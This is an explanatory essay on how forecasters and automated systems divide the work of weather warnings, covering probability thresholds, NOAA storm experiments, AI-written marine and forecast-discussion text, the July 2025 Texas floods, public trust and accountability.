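Suppose a computer gives a 40% chance that a storm will produce a tornado over a town in the next half hour. Whether to warn depends on how bad a false alarm would be compared with a miss. If a false alarm costs the town $200,000 in lost work and disruption, and a tornado does $600,000 more harm when it arrives without a warning, the town should want a warning whenever

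probability × $600,000 > (1 − probability) × $200,000

This is true of any probability above 25%. The general rule for the threshold is

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

At a probability of 40%, the forecaster should warn, because a miss does more harm than a false alarm. If they were equally harmful, the threshold would be 50% and the forecaster should wait.

Forecasters rarely calculate how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but the probabilities at which they issue warnings imply an answer. Calhoun, Satrio and colleagues (2025), in *Creation and Use of Automated Storm-Based Probabilistic Hazard Information*, report that forecasters in American experiments from 2021 to 2024 typically issued warnings at probabilities of 25–60% for tornadoes and 40–75% for severe thunderstorms, which bring large hail or damaging wind. A forecaster who waits until the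 probability of a tornado reaches 25% is treating a miss as three times as bad as a false alarm. One who waits for 60% is treating a false alarm as worse than a miss, which hardly anyone believes about tornadoes.

A more likely explanation is that forecasters discounted the 60%. They had good reason to, because the automated tornado probabilities later proved too high at every level. If tornadoes followed only 30% of the time when the computer showed 60%, a forecaster who warned at 60% would be treating a miss as a little over twice as bad as a false alarm.

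The choice of threshold can matter a great deal even when the usual score barely changes. During an outbreak in North Dakota on 27 and 28 June 2025, Calhoun and colleagues found nearly the same critical success index for thresholds of 80% and 90%. Scaled to 20 tornado reports, their results come to roughly this:

| Warn when the computer shows | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | 17 | 3 | 21 |
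| 90% or more | 11 | 9 | 5 |

Raising the threshold avoids 16 false alarms but misses six more tornadoes. The higher threshold is better only if a miss is less than about 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm, so the town in the example should prefer the lower one.

People have to decide how bad a missed event is, because weather data can't determine that. But they can decide it once, in advance, as the designers of France's automatic flash-flood service did when they set its thresholds. The forecaster on duty then only has to judge whether the computer's probability is right for the current storm. That judgment is a prediction, so a service can test whether forecasters improve on the computer's probability in the same way it tests their other edits.

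Human checks are useful because the tornado algorithm can misclassify wind farms and stray radar echoes as rotating storms. Its developers have filtered out many of the wind-farm errors but say the stray echoes are difficult to remove fully.

Waiting for a person can also delay a warning. In the first North Dakota storm, the computer showed a 50% chance of a tornado at 00:22 UTC. Forecasters issued a tornado warning at 00:38, and a spotter reported a tornado at 00:41. An automatic warning at 50% would have given people 19 minutes' notice instead of three. Using that threshold would also have produced more false alarms that night, since over half the alarms were false even at 80%.

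### Sharing the work on severe storms

The most detailed evidence on how forecasters and computers divide the work of issuing warnings comes from tests that NOAA, the National Weather Service's parent agency, ran each spring from 2014 to 2017. Forecasters worked with live storms and replays of old ones, and attached a changing probability to each storm instead of only drawing a fixed warning area.

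*Evaluation of a Probabilistic Forecasting Methodology for Severe Convective Weather* (2015) covers the first year, which included a controlled comparison on two hailstorms. The forecasters' probabilities were more skilful than ordinary warnings. Higher warning thresholds reduced the area under false alarm but worsened the traditional scores, which the article attributes to applying a method designed for yes-or-no warnings to probabilities. Forecasters no longer had to make a yes-or-no decision about borderline storms, and they found they needed a way to tell people about storms too weak for a warning.

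*Development of a Human–Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events* (Karstens, Correia and colleagues, 2018) describes all four years, involving 30 forecasters and 27 emergency managers. By the second year, forecasters could handle a storm entirely by hand, draw the danger area and let the computer supply other details, let the computer draw the area and change other details themselves, or leave the storm entirely to the computer. They tended to leave weak storms to the computer and take full control of the most dangerous ones.

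In 2015 forecasters made about 60% of the forecasts by hand, even where automated guidance was available. In 2016 they let the computer draw the danger area in more than 80% of forecasts. The guidance for severe thunderstorms had changed little between the two years, but the software for working with it had improved, so their earlier reluctance was partly due to awkward tools. Forecasters continued to make tornado forecasts by hand. In 2015 an algorithm had flagged so many possible tornadoes that they deleted its suggestions and started again.

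When forecasters shared a storm with the computer, they were selective about what they changed:

| Part of the forecast | How often forecasters replaced the computer's version |
|---|---|
| Written discussion | More than 80% |
| Trend in probability | More than 80% in 2016, about 70% or more in 2017 |
| Speed and direction of the storm | 40–50% |
| Outline of the danger area | 10–20% |

The forecasters therefore mostly handled the explanation and the statement of confidence themselves and left the drawing to the computer. But Karstens and colleagues mainly measured how often forecasters made changes and how long the changes took. They didn't score each change, so the results show how forecasters liked to divide the work, but not whether that division gave the best warnings.

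The tests also showed why services still issue yes-or-no warnings. In 2015 emergency managers received only probabilities, and they tried to work out which ones amounted to a warning, because their written plans set out what to do when a warning arrives. The researchers brought warnings back the next year and had forecasters choose the probability that marked the edge of each warning area. The choices varied so much that the researchers dropped the task in 2017. Forecasters also differed in how often they chose a full warning over a milder advisory, from about 50% of the time to 95%. People in neighbouring districts could therefore get different advice about similar storms, which is an argument for a common threshold.

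Flora, Gallo and colleagues (2024) later tested accuracy more directly in *Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance*. In May and June 2022, they randomly assigned participants to forecast with or without machine-learning guidance. Each group had two National Weather Service forecasters and four to six other people, and drew one-hour outlooks for tornadoes, hail and wind. The outlooks made with the guidance scored better for all three hazards. Participants who had the guidance weren't significantly more confident, and they reported looking at more products, so it didn't reduce their work.

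Only an honour system kept the other group from opening the machine-learning pages, and any cheating would have made the guidance look less useful than it was. Comparing the two groups shows how much the guidance helped people, but measuring how much people improved on the guidance would also require scoring the guidance on its own.

Some forecast offices have since used automated storm probabilities during real events. One forecaster told Calhoun and colleagues that a rising tornado probability had prompted a second look at a storm already under a severe thunderstorm warning. The rotation was tightening, and the office issued a tornado warning. The most common complaint about the severe thunderstorm product was that it got storms' movement wrong, in one case by 180 degrees. In both examples, the forecaster could quickly check the output against the radar.

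The developers have also built a prototype that recommends warnings. It could draw a severe thunderstorm warning when the probability passes a default threshold of 40–60%, which forecasters could change with a slider. The developers intend it to save time on less important storms and would add tornadoes later. *Towards a machine-learning enhanced nowcasting tool for storm severity analysis and prediction* (Bölöni, James and colleagues, 2025) describes a German system that already detects thunderstorms, rates their severity and provides warnings for the next hour. The country's weather service uses these warnings when issuing its own.

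### Writing the forecast

Writing takes a lot of skilled time. Met Office meteorologists spend about 2,920 hours a year, an average of eight hours a day, on some of its main marine warning services, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business.

The Met Office and AWS tested AI writing on the Shipping Forecast, which describes the next 24 hours in 31 sea areas, using a small fixed vocabulary and strict rules. *The promising potential of vision language models for the generation of textual weather forecasts* (Steele, Monti and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods. In the first, software turned the forecast data into simple descriptions, and a large language model rewrote them as a bulletin. In the second, the researchers turned most elements of each area's forecast into one-second videos with a frame for every hour, and trained a vision language model, which handles both images and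 text, to write the forecast from the videos.

The language model scored 62% and the video model 52%. Government Transformation's *Case study* gives these figures as "accuracy", but they don't measure whether the forecasts were right about the weather. They measure how closely the words matched those that a Met Office meteorologist had written. Precision is the share of the computer's words that also appear in the meteorologist's text, and recall is the share of the meteorologist's words that the computer produced. The score combines them:

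2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the meteorologist wrote "good, occasionally poor" for visibility. A computer that wrote "good, occasionally moderate" would score 67%, although it left out the poor visibility. One that wrote "mainly good, poor at times" would score only 50%, although it kept the meaning. (It would also break the Shipping Forecast's rules on wording, which is one reason for such a strict test.)

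For visibility, 89% of the video model's words matched the meteorologists', but it produced only half of the words they used. For sea state, it produced 44%. A bulletin that omits information can mislead a sailor even if every word in it is correct. The language model was more complete on visibility and sea state, but scored only 42% on the type of weather, such as rain or fog.

The test was easier than real use in some ways. It covered one winter, and the researchers split the bulletins randomly between training and testing, so the models may have trained on bulletins very similar to those in the test. They also left out forecasts that covered several sea areas, because grouping the areas was a separate step. But two meteorologists writing about the same weather wouldn't always choose the same words, so even a perfect bulletin might score well below 100%. Steele and colleagues don't give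 a score for one meteorologist against another, which would show how far behind the computer was.

The Met Office has no current plans to use AI to write the operational Shipping Forecast. But it plans to apply what it learned to regional forecast scripts, which its operational meteorologists will assess in a live pilot, according to Government Transformation. Their judgements should be more useful than a check for matching words, since a meteorologist can tell a harmless rewording from a dangerous omission.

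The US National Weather Service's forecast discussions explain why the weather will develop as predicted. In *AFDBench*, Singh, Luitel and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write these discussions from the output of a Google AI weather model. They trained it on 6,701 human-written discussions from 11 forecast offices and tested it on discussions from two others.

Training nearly doubled the model's score for professional style, from 0.32 to 0.62. But that score only checks whether the model's text and the forecaster's share terms from a short list that includes "trough" and "ridge", and the training had rewarded the model for using such vocabulary. Its score for faithfulness to the weather data rose from 0.88 to 0.94. A text gets full marks on the temperature part of that score if any number in it is within 3°F of the input temperature, so a text with many different temperatures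 could pass by luck. The model's discussions included only about 14% of the numbers in the forecasters' discussions. Singh and colleagues attribute this to giving the model just one six-hour forecast, when a forecaster's discussion covers several days.

No forecaster judged the results. Singh and colleagues consider the model a drafting tool and expect forecasters to move from writing discussions to editing them. Editing might save time, but a draft could also steer forecasters towards the computer's explanation, much as automated guidance does when people edit from it. A discussion written only from a model's output can make that output easier to read, but it can't add outside evidence, such as the aircraft reports that hurricane forecasters use.

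### Advising people who have to decide

The case for human advisers is that organisations can rarely work out what to do from a forecast alone. The Met Office argues in *How will AI weather forecasts make maximum impacts for users?* that raw data is rarely useful to organisations until trusted experts interpret it. It places its meteorologists alongside air traffic controllers, highway managers and military staff. There they can learn which runway closes first in a crosswind, or how long a road crew needs to load its lorries.

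Emergency managers seem to value the forecaster's written discussion most. At the end of the 2017 storm tests, Karstens and colleagues asked six of them to rate parts of the forecast from 1 to 10 for importance to their decisions. All six gave the discussion a 10, for both tornadoes and severe thunderstorms. The storm's time of arrival came second and the forecaster's confidence third, with the numerical probability further down.

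The ratings, which came from six people making simulated decisions, show that emergency managers want an explanation. They don't show whether a person has to provide it, because the tests included no computer-written discussion for comparison. The computer already worked out the arrival time from the storm's position and movement. The ratings therefore don't quite support Karstens and colleagues' conclusion that forecasters have an "irreplaceable role".

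The ratings also don't show that the discussions led to better decisions. An emergency manager might value a briefing highly but open the same shelters at the same time as they would have without it. The broader figures on benefits don't isolate the adviser's contribution either. The Met Office credits British flood warnings with avoiding up to 10% of flood damage, but that figure covers the whole chain, from the rain forecast to the people who move their belongings upstairs.

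Automated forecasts can also improve the advice forecasters give. Local officials outside a warned area often ask American forecasters whether the warning will reach them. One forecaster told Calhoun and colleagues that the automated storm tracks allowed a "data-driven answer instead of relying 90% on forecaster intuition". Forecasters in the experiments also began discussing the risk of a tornado with officials at probabilities of 10–40%, often before they would issue a warning, which can give officials time to call in staff without sounding the sirens.

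### The Texas floods of July 2025

Before dawn on 4 July 2025, the Guadalupe River in central Texas rose more than 20 feet (6 metres) within a few hours. Flooding in the region killed more than 130 people, including children at a riverside summer camp. The disaster shows that a forecast, a warning and its delivery can turn out very differently on the same night.

The National Weather Service had issued a flood watch the previous afternoon, meaning that flooding was possible. It expected as much as 5 to 7 inches (13 to 18 cm) of rain in isolated places, but some places got considerably more. The forecast was right about the danger, but forecasters couldn't tell which valley would get the heaviest rain.

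At 1:14 am, the service issued a flash flood warning that included part of Kerr County, where most of the victims died. At 4:03 am it declared a flash flood emergency, its most serious alert. The first alert came some hours before the worst of the flood, so the problem was not a lack of warning, though an earlier switch to the strongest wording might have helped.

Many people never received the warning or didn't act on it because they were asleep, mobile phone coverage along the river was patchy, and the county had no sirens there. A more accurate rain forecast might have persuaded the camps to move people the evening before, but a faster automatic warning would have done little to help someone whose phone had no signal.

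The local forecast office's warning coordination meteorologist, who works with local officials between and during emergencies, had also taken early retirement that spring. The office had extra forecasters on duty that night, and nobody has shown that filling the post would have changed the outcome. But the job could matter in such a case. Software can telephone an official at 1 am, but a person has to make sure beforehand that officials have a plan for who will be awake to take the call and who will knock on doors.

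### Trust and accountability

A service may also keep people involved because the public trusts them. The Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts* (2026) describes a survey in which around 80% of people said they would be confident making decisions with forecasts from physics-based models, compared with about 40% for possible AI forecasts. In the same survey, 78% thought physics-based forecasts were accurate, and about 45% thought AI forecasts would be.

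Part of this gap comes from lack of experience. Around a fifth of people didn't know how accurate AI forecasts would be, compared with less than 1% for physics-based ones. Among people who gave an opinion, about 56% expected AI forecasts to be accurate and 79% expected physics-based ones to be. That narrows the gap from 33 percentage points to about 23, which is still large. The lead researcher, Edward Pope, calls the public's attitude "rational scepticism" and expects trust to take time to build.

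The survey compared two kinds of computer model, so it doesn't show that people want a forecaster to check the result. Much of the British public already uses automated forecasts on a phone. In the Met Office's follow-up survey on its June 2026 red warning for extreme heat, 96% of people in the area knew about the warning and 97% of those reported acting on it, which is about 93% of everyone there. This strong response doesn't show that people want a forecaster's check either, because they might respond just as well to an automatic warning under the same name, at least until it raised a few false alarms.

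There is even less evidence about presenters. Brockway reports in *Could AI cost me my job as a weather forecaster?* that broadcasters in some countries have tried AI-generated weather presenters. Aidan McGivern, a Met Office meteorologist, told Brockway that viewers want presenters they trust. That is plausible, but both men present or explain the weather for a living, so they have a stake in its being true.

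Accountability mostly rests with institutions. The World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations agency for weather, has long wanted each country's national weather service to be the single authoritative voice for official warnings. Under that principle, a warning should carry the service's name, but whether someone there has to approve it is left open.

American law gives little reason to keep a forecaster just so that someone can be sued. After a storm killed fishermen off Massachusetts in 1980, a trial judge ordered the government to pay damages because the National Weather Service had not repaired a wind sensor on a buoy. In *Brown v. United States* (1986), a federal appeals court overturned the decision because the law protects such choices about how to run a public service. The ruling concerned the agency's decisions about its equipment, not the skill of the forecaster on duty.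 Other countries have different rules, and contracts may make private forecasting companies liable.

A forecaster who signs off on a warning may also have less control over it than the signature suggests. Suppose a computer recommends warnings for 12 storms and the forecaster has two minutes to review them. That leaves ten seconds for each, enough to catch a warning in the wrong county but not to study the storm. If one of these warnings proves badly wrong, it would be unfair to blame only the forecaster, because the people who chose the threshold, tested the software and set the number of forecasters on shift had more influence over the result. They can answer for it only if the service records what the computer recommended, what the forecaster changed and why.

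The French dam managers want someone they can call during a flood, and an inquiry six months later can't provide that kind of accountability.

### Is interpreting safer from automation than operating?

The storm tests suggest that interpreting was less likely to be automated than outlining storms, at least in 2017. Forecasters let the computer draw the outlines but wrote most of the explanations themselves. Language models have since made the writing easier to automate, and the people developing them expect to use them for more than bulletins. Edward Steele of the Met Office told Government Transformation that AI could one day use someone's calendar to work out that they will be walking to the shops at 10 am, and suggest an umbrella.

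The Met Office describes expert human interpretation as "indispensable" and says that meteorologists will continue to check model output and assess its uncertainty. It knows its users well, but it also employs the meteorologists, so it may have an interest in defending their role, and it doesn't cite a test comparing human advice with automated advice.

Job titles are probably a poor guide to which work will still need people. A hydrologist who phones a dam operator about a planned release is operating the forecast system, and a meteorologist who learns that a county's only rescue boat is under repair is interpreting the forecast. Both are hard to replace because they find out information that no data feed contains, but they become easier to replace if someone starts entering it into a shared system.

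Advice of this kind is also expensive. Met Office meteorologists spent more than 1,000 days over three years supporting eight renewable energy installations, or about 42 days a year for each. A wind farm can pay for that, but a family planning a day at the beach can't. Automated advice for the family would take little work away from forecasters, because very few people have ever had personal advice from one.
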